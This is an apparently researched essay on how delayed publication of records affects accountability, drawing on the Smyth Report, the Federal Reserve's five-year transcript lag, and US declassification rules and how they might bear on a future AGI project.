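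One late cut to the Smyth Report backfired. Some fission products absorb neutrons and can shut down a reactor, and one of them, xenon, had nearly stopped the Hanford plant from working. The first version of the report alluded to the problem in one sentence, which Groves removed from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators noticed the difference between the versions, which drew their attention to the problem.

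The report reached a large American audience as well. It was on the *New York Times* bestseller list from October 1945 to January 1946, while Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy. The Senate set up a special committee on atomic energy in late October. The resulting law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, gave control to a civilian commission and created Restricted Data, a legal category of secret nuclear information. Smyth found it hard to see how the public debate could have happened if people had known less, and he said the same of the discussion of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal for international control.

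That is plausible, though no one can know how the debate would have gone without the report. On some points the senators needed other evidence. In February 1946, the aviation expert Alexander de Seversky told them that about 200 bombers carrying incendiaries could have done as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. An Army general who had led a survey of the ruins put the figure at 703 or more. Smyth's narrative couldn't settle this because it stopped at the end of June 1945, before the bombing.

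The Smyth Report stopped before the most controversial decision, to use the bomb on Japan. It helped Americans decide what to do next with atomic energy, but they could not read it until after the United States had dropped both bombs.

### Did anyone behave differently?

Smyth's letters and later recollections, and Stimson's diary entry, contain no evidence that the prospect of a report changed a decision about safety, spending or the use of the bomb. This doesn't prove that it had no effect, since people seldom record that they behaved well because an account might be published. Some major choices also came too early for the report to influence them, including the site of Los Alamos and the decision in late 1943 to give implosion top priority. The leaders expected to have to account for the money with or without a report, and Smyth mentioned the need to justify public spending as one motive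 for the report. Any extra care they took over costs could therefore have come from that expectation rather than from the prospect of publication.

The nearest the report came to a good effect was that writing it gave Smyth, an insider, a reason to put dissent on paper. He told Oppenheimer that he had expected the editors to remove his critical comments, but had included them in the draft "to record the existence of such opinions". However, he was writing for whoever might read the draft, and the public version omitted the Los Alamos criticism.

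Other people tried to protect their reputations by editing the report. Oppenheimer suggested replacing "setback" with "surprise" in one place, though he called it a matter of judgement. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's day-to-day operations, worried about how the report divided credit. He also wanted a statement that the Army's only responsibility for the report was asking Smyth to write it. It is usually easier for people to change the account by which others will judge them, if they can, than to change what they do.

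The lag from commission to release was only about 17 months, too short for discounting to matter much, and Congress and the courts were certain to outlast it. The expected loss was low mainly because p, the chance that a true record of misconduct would come out, was low. Groves controlled the text, so the report did little to raise p for anything he wanted to hide. For example, it did not mention the hospital patients whom project doctors had begun to inject with plutonium in April 1945.

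The report's clearest intended effect on conduct was to discourage people from talking, and Smyth believed that the official limit had prevented further unofficial disclosures. The limit also affected outsiders. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had not worked on the bomb, held seminars on the physics behind the report and submitted a book on the subject in 1946. The son of one member, responding to Graham's article, said that security concerns delayed the book until 1948 and that officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion.

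### When the underlying records came out

Releasing the project's own papers was a separate, much slower process. Scientists wanted more openness, and contractors wanted the Army to declassify reports on their wartime work, so in November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, describes how a committee that included Oppenheimer sorted the project's production and research subjects into three groups: those to release at once, those whose release would serve the country's long-term interests, and those to keep secret. Laboratory directors then chose documents and sent them to expert reviewers. The first declassification guides appeared in March 1946, and by the end of the year the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, which many outside scientists dismissed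 as insignificant.

This process released technical papers, but records of who made which decisions took longer to come out. After the war, project staff wrote a much fuller account, the 35-volume Manhattan District History. They could include secrets because the history was classified, and most of it became public only in the 1960s and 1970s. Some technical details have stayed secret even longer. Wellerstein noted in 2017 that much about the gaseous diffusion barriers was still classified.

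Later releases let readers judge the leaders on matters the Smyth Report left out. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper article, describes papers showing that some scientists had urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them. The committee advising Stimson had assumed from the start that the United States would use the bomb and never seriously weighed the objections. By 1963, Truman had been out of office for ten years and Stimson had been dead for thirteen.

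## What a five-year lag did to debate at the US central bank

The closest thing to an experiment on delayed publication took place at the FOMC, which sets US interest rates. In October 1993 most of its members learned that staff had kept transcripts of meetings they had believed were private. Within weeks they had good reason to expect that anything they said in future meetings would be made public five years later. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after this change.

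The seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in Washington and the presidents of its 12 regional banks all join the FOMC's debates, but only 12 of the 19 have a vote at any one time. They meet eight times a year.

### How members found out about the transcripts

The FOMC had used a five-year lag before. In the 1960s the committee began to release detailed accounts of its meetings after about five years, according to *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. In 1975 a law student, David Merrill, sued to see that year's papers much sooner, and two courts ruled for Merrill. The Fed stopped releasing detailed accounts in 1976, according to the Texas Observer (1994).

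Staff went on taping the meetings to help them write short minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and filed a copy. By 1993 the files covered 17 years of meetings.

Representative Henry Gonzalez of Texas, who chaired the House Banking Committee, had long accused the Fed of secrecy. He wanted it to videotape its meetings and release the tapes in as little as 60 days. Newspapers added to the pressure by printing accurate reports of the FOMC's decisions weeks before the official announcement, which suggested a leak.

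Most members learned of the transcripts in a conference call on 15 October 1993, as the Fed prepared for a hearing before Gonzalez's committee. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, opposed publication. He told the committee that members would stop testing half-formed ideas if they expected their remarks to become public, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Under growing pressure, the FOMC soon agreed to release its old transcripts with a five-year lag. It formally extended the rule to new transcripts on 2 February 1995, but Hansen and colleagues argue that members had assumed since November 1993 that these would be released too.

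Several members thought three years would be long enough. Todd writes that the FOMC chose five mainly because Greenspan and others believed it was the longest lag the Justice Department would defend against a Freedom of Information Act request for the transcripts. There is no sign that anyone asked which lag would have the best effect on members' conduct.

In practice the lag is longer than five years. The FOMC releases a whole year's transcripts together, according to its *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page. Those for 2009 came out in March 2015, so readers waited more than six years to see what members said in January 2009, during the financial crisis.

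### More homework, fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues collected the transcripts of all 149 regular meetings under Greenspan, from August 1987 to January 2006. They divided each meeting into two parts. In the economic discussion, members spoke about the state of the economy after weeks of preparation. In the policy discussion, Greenspan said what he wanted to do about interest rates and the others responded. A discipline effect should be easiest to see in the first part and a conformity effect in the second.

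They used an algorithm to sort the vocabulary of the transcripts into 40 topics. Each topic is a weighted list of words that tend to occur together, such as words about inflation or trade, and the algorithm estimates how much of a member's speech belongs to each one. To link topics to dissent, they used data from Meade (2005), who had read the transcripts for 1989–97 and noted whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. They worked out which topics went with disagreement in these 1,205 recorded preferences, and could then use the topics a member talked about to estimate how likely that member was to be dissenting.

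The main results cover the 19 people who were members at the time of the discovery, from 1989 to 1997. After November 1993, these members used 53% more numbers in the economic discussion. In the policy discussion, they spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Longer speeches had replaced some of the back-and-forth, much as Greenspan had feared.

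Other things changed at about the same time. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections, and new research was making debates about monetary policy more technical at every central bank. To separate publication from these changes, Hansen and colleagues compared members who had spent different lengths of time in the Fed. Career concerns should be strongest among newcomers. The regression is

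y_it = α_i + δ_t + η × E_it + φ × (T_t × E_it) + ε_it

On the left, y_it is a measure of how member i spoke at meeting t, such as how many numbers they used. On the right, α_i stands for the member's usual habits and δ_t for anything that affected everyone at that meeting. E_it is the member's years of experience in the Fed, η is the ordinary effect of a year's experience, and ε_it is the remaining variation. T_t is 0 before November 1993 and 1 afterwards, so φ measures how much the effect of experience changed once members expected publication.

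For numbers in the economic discussion, φ is −0.21, so a newcomer's count rose by about four more per meeting than the count of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. The table gives the same comparison for other measures, as a percentage of the average before the discovery.

| Change among newcomers, relative to colleagues with 20 more years in the Fed | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
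|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech on data topics | +24% | no clear change |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's choice of topics | −1% to −7% | +5.5% on one of three measures |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more and brought new subjects to the economic discussion, then taken less part in the argument over policy. The effect on dissent is small. The increase of 3.5% is about three percentage points, and it is not statistically significant when the algorithm uses 70 topics instead of 40.

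The comparison can only detect differences between newcomers and veterans. If publication made all 19 members equally cautious, δ_t would absorb the change and the table would show no effect.

As a check, Hansen and colleagues also pretended that the discovery had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 47.5% around this false date, almost exactly as much as around the real one. The estimate for the false date is too noisy to be statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to chance. Still, it weakens one of the main pieces of evidence for discipline. The result for numbers in the policy discussion is more convincing, because the change around the false date went the other way.

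Extra preparation should make a newcomer's remarks more useful to colleagues, and conformity should make them less useful. To find out which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method similar to PageRank, which ranks web pages. Members score highly if their colleagues go on to talk about the same topics, especially if those colleagues are influential too. Relative to veterans, newcomers' influence on the committee rose by 2% to 7% within a meeting, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and by 1% to 5.5% from one meeting to the next. Their influence on what Greenspan said at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

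The conclusion that newcomers gained influence is less secure than the finding that members spoke differently. The influence scores are shares of a fixed total, so newcomers' scores could have risen because veterans became less informative. Conformity could also raise the score for influence on the next meeting, since a newcomer who sticks to Greenspan's topics today will probably match some of what he says next time. The score for influence within a meeting mostly avoids this problem because it starts from the economic discussion, where newcomers moved away from their colleagues' topics, but it provides only weak evidence that they influenced Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues don't claim that the Fed's decisions improved.

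### Did members disagree less?

Formal votes reveal little about disagreement, because FOMC members usually vote with the chair even if they have argued against the proposal. A revised table from Meade's study shows that members without a vote disagreed about interest rates 19.3% of the time in discussion. Voting members disagreed 11.8% of the time in discussion, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. The overall rate in discussion was about 15%, half the roughly 30% given in the abstract of the original article, *The FOMC*.

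*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared discussions before and after the discovery and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. Their 2004 working paper with the same title found the change in opinions on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's leaning about its next move. *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?* (Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg, 2015) used linear algebra to trace how the text of the discussions changed over time.

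Hansen and colleagues object that earlier studies of the transcripts compare averages before and after 1993 and so can't rule out other causes. When they applied their own method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, newcomers seemed to dissent less than veterans, but the result was not statistically significant. Fehrler and Hughes also found conformity in a laboratory experiment, where they controlled the conditions.

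*The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation* (Woolley and Gardner, 2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion. According to their summary of the research, they listed words and phrases that people use when they reason, then counted the sentences containing them in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% after it, but most of the rise began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they allowed for who was in the chair, economic conditions and other factors, publication had no significant effect. Members used fewer contractions such as "don't" at first, but this soon wore off.

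The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Gardner and Woolley's method counts a sentence in a prepared speech the same as one in a live argument, so members could become more scripted without lowering the score. But Gardner and Woolley's complaint about Meade and Stasavage is fair, because disagreement with Greenspan was already low, the fall was small, and new members with moderate views were joining the committee. Leadership better explains a change in 1987 than one in 1993, since Greenspan was chairman both before and after the discovery, though his growing reputation could still have discouraged dissent.

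A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), questions whether less dissent is a bad thing. It covers 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. Before the discovery, governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Afterwards the rate fell by about ten percentage points for governors and four for regional presidents. Using a model of members' competence, policy preferences and concern for reputation, the study estimates that publication made them more likely to recommend the right policy overall, although it helped in recessions and did harm in booms. Most of the benefit came from members who suppressed their own biases to look competent and impartial, so losing some of the dissent may have improved decisions.

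The model can only estimate which policy was right, because nobody has an independent list of correct interest rates. Iaryczower and colleagues also treat the whole period from 1970 to 1993 as secret, but until 1976 the FOMC released detailed accounts after five years. Members then had good reason to expect that outsiders would read their arguments.

The same study found that publication changed which audience some members tried to please. Regional presidents became more inclined to support lower interest rates when unemployment in their own districts was high compared with the national rate. People who expect publication may behave better by the standards of the readers they care about most, who aren't necessarily the general public.

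### Conversations before the meeting

Members can also avoid the record by talking beforehand. The FOMC's policy is close to the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 open-meetings law, which forbids a private meeting of the whole committee before the official one. Members can still talk in pairs. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning.

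None of these studies shows whether such conversations became more common after 1993. Hansen and colleagues doubt that they explain the changes in the transcripts, because the results get stronger when they leave out the governors, who work near the chairman and can easily meet him. There is also no sign that the committee moved its debates to formal conference calls, which are much easier to count than informal conversations. During the study period, it held 27 calls before November 1993, including five about the transcript affair, and only eight afterward.

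### Warsh's case for switching off the recorder

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Fed in May 2026, has argued for years that recording a whole meeting spoils the debate. In 2014 he reviewed the practices of the Bank of England, whose interest rate committee met over two days. Members debated freely on the first day and usually read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. After his review, the Bank stopped recording the first day and agreed to publish transcripts of the second after eight years. Hansen and colleagues think this was sensible, because members do their thinking before the second day, which leaves little spontaneous debate for publication to discourage.

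Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (May 2026) reports that Warsh wants something similar at the Fed. He would record only the final round, in which members explain their votes. In a 2023 interview for a forthcoming book, he said that policymakers hedge because they "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight".

Donald Kohn, a former vice chair who was on the Fed's staff when it decided what to do with the old transcripts, told Reuters that publication had impeded discussion to some extent, but that members had also prepared better. He added that recent chairs had also reduced spontaneity by hearing colleagues' views before meetings. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed's relations with politicians, warned that people would become suspicious as soon as they learned that the recorder was off.

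Kohn's account fits the evidence best. Newcomers used more data and asked fewer questions, and Warsh's plan is meant to preserve the greater use of data while reversing the drop in questions. Binder warns about trust, which none of the transcript studies measures.

The FOMC adopted the five-year lag itself and can change it. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that by June Warsh had already shortened the post-meeting statement and removed its guidance about future interest rates. *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (Derby, 2026) describes the broad review of how the Fed makes policy that he announced that month. One of the review's task forces is due to report on the transcripts around the end of the year, but no report had appeared by early December.

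Robert Hetzel, a retired economist from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, wants more openness instead. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports that he called in October for the Fed to publish both its transcripts and the Tealbook sooner. The Tealbook contains the staff's forecast for each meeting and stays secret for five calendar years. Hetzel argues in *A Fed Lost at Sea* (2026) that outsiders can't understand or judge the committee's decisions without it, and that the Fed should release it when each meeting starts.

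Hetzel's proposal for the forecasts is compatible with Warsh's proposal for the debates. A committee could publish the evidence it used almost immediately and still hold its first round of debate in private.

### Longer lags at other central banks

The Fed's lag is the shortest among four large central banks. The last column of the table shows how much of the incentive to work harder remains despite the delay, calculated using the earlier formula for career concerns with a discount factor of 0.95 a year.

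| Central bank | Record | Lag | Incentive left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Transcript of the whole meeting | 5 to 6 years | 74–77% |
| Bank of England | Transcript of the second day only | 8 years | 66% |
| Bank of Japan | Transcript of the whole meeting | 10 years | 60% |
| European Central Bank | No transcript; minutes of meetings before 2015 | 30 years | 21% |

Retirement would lower these percentages. Even at the Fed, the transcript can arrive too late for some people who might use it. Regional presidents serve renewable five-year terms, so a bank's directors decide at least once whether to reappoint their president before they can read what the president said in a given meeting.

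Gardner and Woolley think an eight-year lag is more than enough to protect debate at the Bank of England, because they found no lasting harm from the Fed's five-year lag. But a longer lag weakens the incentive to prepare. The Fed has used only one lag since 1993, so its transcripts can't show whether a three-year lag would have worked better or how quickly the effects would fade with a longer one.

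### What carries over to an AGI project

A five-year lag was short enough to change how central bankers spoke, so a similar rule would probably affect people in an AGI project who expect careers afterwards. A junior researcher might bring better evidence to a safety review but ask fewer questions once the leaders had stated their view. Losing those questions could matter more than it does at a central bank, which can usually reverse a bad interest rate decision at its next meeting. Publishing written assessments while leaving some discussion unrecorded might preserve both the evidence and the questions.

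None of this shows that delayed publication prevents wrongdoing. The studies count how often speakers used numbers, asked questions and disagreed, which are signs of preparation and candour. The FOMC is also a poor test of deterrence, because there seems to have been little misconduct in its meetings to deter. Todd, writing for part of the Fed, says the old transcripts showed officials doing their jobs, without the scheming that some critics had expected. Anyone can check this against the transcripts, and the officials in them thought that no outsider would ever read them. The leaks to newspapers were more serious, but a recording of the meeting would not have shown who was responsible.

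FOMC members also had much less control over how others would judge them than the leaders of a secret AGI project would have. Even before 1993, the public learned the committee's decisions within weeks and could see what happened to prices and jobs. The leaders of a secret project could hide their decisions as well as their discussions.

This makes the Bank of England's compromise riskier for an AGI project. When a central bank leaves the first day of a meeting unrecorded, historians mainly lose the arguments behind a decision that is already public. The leaders of an AGI project could use the unrecorded day to plan something they would never admit to on the recorded second day, such as hiding a dangerous test result or taking control of the system for themselves.

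## How automatic declassification works and why records stay secret

The US government's rule for military, diplomatic and intelligence secrets covers a far wider range of records than the FOMC's rule, which covers one committee's transcripts. The government's rule would probably apply to a national AGI project of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse describes. The current version, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), dates from December 2009 and states that "No information may remain classified indefinitely". The order covers a private company's papers only if a federal agency controls them through a contract, licence or similar arrangement.

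### From classification to the 25-year deadline

Suppose a Pentagon official writes a secret memo in June 2026 about a military AI system that failed a safety test. Whoever classifies the information must be able to describe the damage disclosure would do, and must set a date or event when the secrecy will end. If no earlier date makes sense, the default is ten years, but the classifying official can choose up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer.

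Most classified documents repeat secrets that someone else has already classified, and anyone writing one must copy the latest declassification date from the sources. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* reports that in 2017 agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 for each original. One overcautious date can therefore spread to hundreds of later documents. The government has published no overall count since, because the agencies' data were poor.

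If the memo has permanent historical value, a second deadline applies. Its secret status lapses on 31 December 2051, the end of the year in which it turns 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". Records without such value can stay secret until their scheduled destruction.

Some delays don't require anyone to show that the memo is still dangerous. An agency can treat up to ten years of related papers as a single block and count the 25 years from the newest, so the oldest may wait 35 years. It can delay media that are difficult or costly to review by up to five more years, and these might include an AI system's logs. If staff overlook some records, the agency can have up to three years after discovering the mistake to review them.

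A declassified record can still be withheld from the public under privacy law or other statutes. Information whose classification expired on the date its classifier chose can also be reclassified if the government has never officially released it and a senior official decides, document by document, that it still meets the standards for classification.

### Nine grounds for an exemption

An agency head can exempt specific information from the 25-year rule if its release would clearly do one of the following:

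1. reveal a human source or a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, or weaken an intelligence method that is in use, available or under development
2. help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction
3. impair American code-making or code-breaking
4. impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon system
5. reveal war plans that are still in effect
6. seriously harm foreign relations or current diplomacy
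7. make it harder to protect the president and other officials
8. seriously impair current emergency plans, or reveal current vulnerabilities in systems or infrastructure that matter to national security
9. break a law, treaty or international agreement.

Many of an AGI project's records could fit this list. A model that analyses intercepted messages could count as an intelligence method, and a report on how to defeat the model's safeguards could count as evidence of a current vulnerability. The minutes of an argument about whether to delay training would fit less easily, unless they quoted such material. The order does not allow officials to keep something secret to avoid embarrassment or to hide lawbreaking or error.

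At least a year before the deadline, the agency must apply for the exemption to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials mostly from the departments and agencies that hold the secrets. The panel can refuse the exemption or shorten it. An agency head who disagrees can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret during the appeal.

The Information Security Oversight Office, or ISOO, supervises the system and publishes the list of approved exemptions. Its August 2026 notice, ISOO (2026), covers 32 agencies and military commands. Of these, 28 can use at least one of the nine grounds to keep information secret past 50 years, and seven can do so past 75. The table shows how many grounds some of them can use at each stage.

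| Agency | Past 25 years | Past 50 years | Past 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| National Security Agency | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| National Reconnaissance Office (spy satellites) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Department of Energy | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Department of State | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 |
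| US Mint | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures don't measure how much each agency withholds, since an approved ground covers only the information the agency described to the panel. They also leave out the separate 50-year exemptions for human sources and weapon designs.

If the Pentagon wins an exemption for the memo, the memo's secrecy should lapse by the end of 2076, when it is 50 years old. A further exemption could extend the secrecy to the end of 2101, and the panel could then approve another. The order sets no final date, so its rule that "no information may remain classified indefinitely" means in practice that an agency has to keep renewing the secrecy.

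Agencies can also, with the panel's approval, write an exemption into the guides that staff use when they first classify information, according to a September 2025 notice (ISOO, 2025). A new record can then stay secret for up to 50 years after its creation, and its author would know from the start that the 25-year deadline did not apply.

### The first deadline slipped by more than six years

Automatic declassification began with an order that President Clinton signed in April 1995. Agencies had accumulated far more secret paper than they could read, and Clinton gave them five years to deal with the older records before secrecy lapsed. Aftergood (2021), in *A "Drop Dead" Date for Classified Info*, recalls that the first draft of the order would have ended all secrecy after 40 years. Aftergood and other campaigners for openness objected that this was too long. The final order cut the period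 to 25 years but added nine exemptions, so agencies had to search the files for exempt information, and release became much less certain than under the draft.

Agencies didn't finish in time. Clinton extended the deadline in 1999, and in 2003 President George W. Bush amended the 1995 order, *Executive Order 12958*, to move the deadline to 31 December 2006. The deadline for records that concerned several agencies was later still.

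The order did make agencies open many files. David (2007), in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, found that agencies were finally reviewing records they had locked away for years and were declassifying a fairly large share. However, they had exempted many high-level documents, and readers had trouble obtaining the records that were declassified. High-level documents are the most likely to show who made a bad decision, so a large number of declassified pages can give a misleading picture of accountability.

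Obama's 2009 order created a National Declassification Center to coordinate the work and removed the intelligence chief's power to block declassification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, Obama also told agencies to make a backlog of 400 million pages available by the end of 2013. Meeting that deadline meant processing about 270,000 pages every day, including weekends.

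The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, depends on Congress for funding, and lets the president overrule the appeals panel, although the White House's *21st Century Government* advertised its "enforceable deadlines". Any later president can also replace the order, and there will be six presidential elections before the memo is 25 years old.

Congress can give outsiders more power than this. In early December 2026 it passed a bill that would let survivors and state attorneys general sue the Justice Department for files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Congress passes stronger Epstein files bill to force DOJ compliance*, the department was still holding 3 million pages despite an earlier law ordering their disclosure.

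### Several agencies can object to one document

If the Pentagon memo quotes a CIA report, the Pentagon can't decide alone to release that part. The declassification centre has to refer it to the CIA, which normally has a year to object before its claim lapses. The year starts only when the centre sends the referral, and the order sets no deadline for sending it.

Each additional agency makes full release less likely. If, for illustration, each agency with an interest in a document independently has a 20% chance of objecting to something in it, the chance that none objects is 80% with one agency, 51% with three and 33% with five. Documents about the biggest decisions tend to involve the most agencies. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes cases in which the State Department approves a document for release and the CIA then overrules it.

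The National Archives holds many of these files but can't declassify another agency's information. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to double the Archives' budget and let it declassify other agencies' information once the records are 25 years old. The institute also proposes that each agency spend the equivalent of 10% of its classification costs on declassification. This would give agencies a reason to keep fewer secrets, because each new one would increase the amount they had to spend.

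Reviewers' incentives also favour withholding. The order allows punishment both for releasing a page wrongly and for withholding one wrongly, but wrongful withholding is much harder to detect because outsiders can't see what was on the page. A reviewer who releases a page that gets someone killed may face an inquiry, while one who withholds a harmless page will probably never hear about it.

### Nuclear secrets have no 25-year limit

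The order leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act, which sets no age at which nuclear weapons information becomes public. The same is true of Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and is still secret despite its name.

These rules also slow the release of other records. After agencies accidentally released files containing nuclear secrets, Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring a page-by-page check of records unless they are highly unlikely to contain such secrets. Staff may therefore have to read a box of old diplomatic papers before releasing it, even though the 25-year rule was meant to make that unnecessary.

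Congress could create a similar category for AGI. It could reasonably include the model weights and some training methods, because they could remain dangerous for longer than any fixed lag. But a broad definition could also cover a safety board's minutes, which would then have no release date.

### The Kennedy assassination files

Congress tried a stricter rule for records of President Kennedy's assassination. Brandon's *Populist Transparency* recounts that Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK* renewed public doubts about the official account, and a law followed in October 1992. The law set up an independent board to review the files and required agencies to disclose everything by October 2017 unless the president authorised further secrecy. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Current Status of the JFK Records Collection*, the collection grew to over 5 million pages, and the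 government declassified the vast majority at the outset.

When the 2017 deadline arrived, President Trump gave agencies another six months to review the records they were still withholding, and then extended the deadline to October 2021. President Biden postponed release in 2021 and again in 2022. In 2023 he left the release of the remaining material to plans that the agencies had drawn up.

Trump ordered the full release of the Kennedy assassination records in January 2025. On 18 March the government began to publish about 80,000 pages without redactions, according to ODNI's *Previously-Classified President John F. Kennedy Assassination Collection Records Now Released*. The National Archives (2025) made them available in under 24 hours. Agencies had spent more than seven years past the deadline deciding whether these pages were safe to publish. Their review stopped delaying release once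 a president wanted the pages out, and Trump could have given the same order in 2017.

Even then, some papers remained under court seal or grand jury secrecy. PBS's *What to know about the release of files* reported that the FBI had just found about 2,400 more records related to the assassination. On 30 November 2026, a House task force concluded that the law's demand for full disclosure "has not yet been fully met", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets Releases Report*. *Read the new JFK assassination report in full* (Mollman, 2026) adds that agencies had released 2,709 documents under Trump's order, more than half from the CIA, and that the task force found the earlier postponements unjustified.

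The Declassification Board had said that everything withheld from the collection as classified had now been released. Both statements could be true, because the task force was also looking for records that should have been in the collection but weren't, and a deadline can release only the files that someone has identified.

The task force accused three senior CIA officers of misleading earlier investigators about how much the agency knew of Lee Harvey Oswald, the accused assassin. One of them, Richard Helms, told the official inquiry in 1964 that the agency's information was "probably minimal", although it had gathered at least 180 pages. By 2026 all three officers were dead. The findings show how an official can escape judgement because the record comes out too late. They don't show that the CIA took part in the assassination or knew of a plot.

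### The 9/11 records

Government records from the year of the September 11 attacks reach the 25-year deadline for automatic declassification on 31 December 2026, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025) predicted that the rule would not open them. The 9/11 Commission had compiled nearly 570 cubic feet of records, perhaps 1.4 million pages, and a large percentage were still classified.

The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000 to advise the president, had pressed for two sets of the Commission's papers to be declassified. One was a 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefs had reported about al-Qaida in the three years before the attacks, and the other was a set of interviews with presidents and senior officials. In September 2021, Biden ordered agencies to review their 9/11 records, according to the Congressional Research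 Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). The interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney came out in redacted form in 2022, but five others had still not been released by 1 September 2026, according to *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records*, a post by brogers (2026) on the Board's blog.

Ten days later, on the 25th anniversary, the government released the summary and the five interviews. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026), the Board had appealed for the summary in 2022 and written to Trump in June 2026. The National Security Council then told the appeals panel to review the papers, and officials went through them line by line.

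The CIA also published several dozen of the briefs themselves, many with redactions. One from 1998 warned that al-Qaida "may fly an explosive-packed airplane into a US city". The Associated Press' *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026) found little new about the planning of the attacks. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called the release "an act of exceptional transparency", which suggests he saw it as a favour to the public rather than something the rules required.

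The dates support that reading. The oldest brief was from February 1998, so its 25-year deadline had passed at the end of 2023, but it was still secret. The Commission worked from 2002 to 2004, so papers it created would normally reach their deadlines between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. Some records came out late and others early because officials had chosen an anniversary for the release. The approaching date probably helped the Board attract attention, but it took a letter to the president and a special review to open the files.

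The rule's real test for records from 2001 comes on 31 December. The Board says that more 9/11 records still need review.

### A final date with no review

Aftergood wants to bring back what officials called the "drop dead" date in Clinton's first draft. Once a record reached a certain age, it would be declassified without anyone having to read it, refer it to another agency or stamp it. Steven Garfinkel, who ran ISOO at the time, favoured 40 years because reviewers were already declassifying far more than 99% of material that old.

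Agencies can object that the remaining 1% includes some of their most dangerous secrets. Someone who began to spy for the US at 25 would be only 65 when the record opened, and people may refuse to become informants if they know the promise of secrecy will expire. A chemical weapon design still works after 40 years. Releasing files without review can also harm people who have nothing to do with national security. The Kennedy release of March 2025 exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, some of them still alive.

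Aftergood accepts that nuclear secrets and some information covered by treaties would need separate treatment, and he would allow rare exceptions for other old documents that are still dangerous. He also argues that foreign spies have already penetrated so many government systems that the added risk from releasing records is tolerable. This argument is weak for informants, because publication would reveal their names to every government and criminal group that hadn't already stolen them.

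Exceptions create another difficulty, because someone has to search the files for documents that qualify. Officials could avoid this by storing names and weapon designs separately when they first write a record, so that the rest could be released without review. That would be much easier for a new project than for old archives.

A 40-year limit would still do little to restrain officials. In the earlier example of the hidden test result, certain publication after 40 years gives an expected loss of about 13, assuming someone could still impose the penalty. A 25-year rule with a 50% chance of release gives almost the same expected loss, which was too small to deter, so making release certain would only roughly offset the extra 15 years.

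### Whether AI can clear the backlog

AI could make review much less work. The State Department tested machine learning on old diplomatic cables in 2022 and 2023, training it on earlier decisions by human reviewers. The department reported that the software agreed with its reviewers 97–99% of the time and could cut their work by more than 60%.

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes two other efforts. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), at the University of Maryland, was testing AI models on real data to find out which could help with declassification. The CIA demonstrated several tools it uses to speed up parts of its own review. The report gives no accuracy figures for either.

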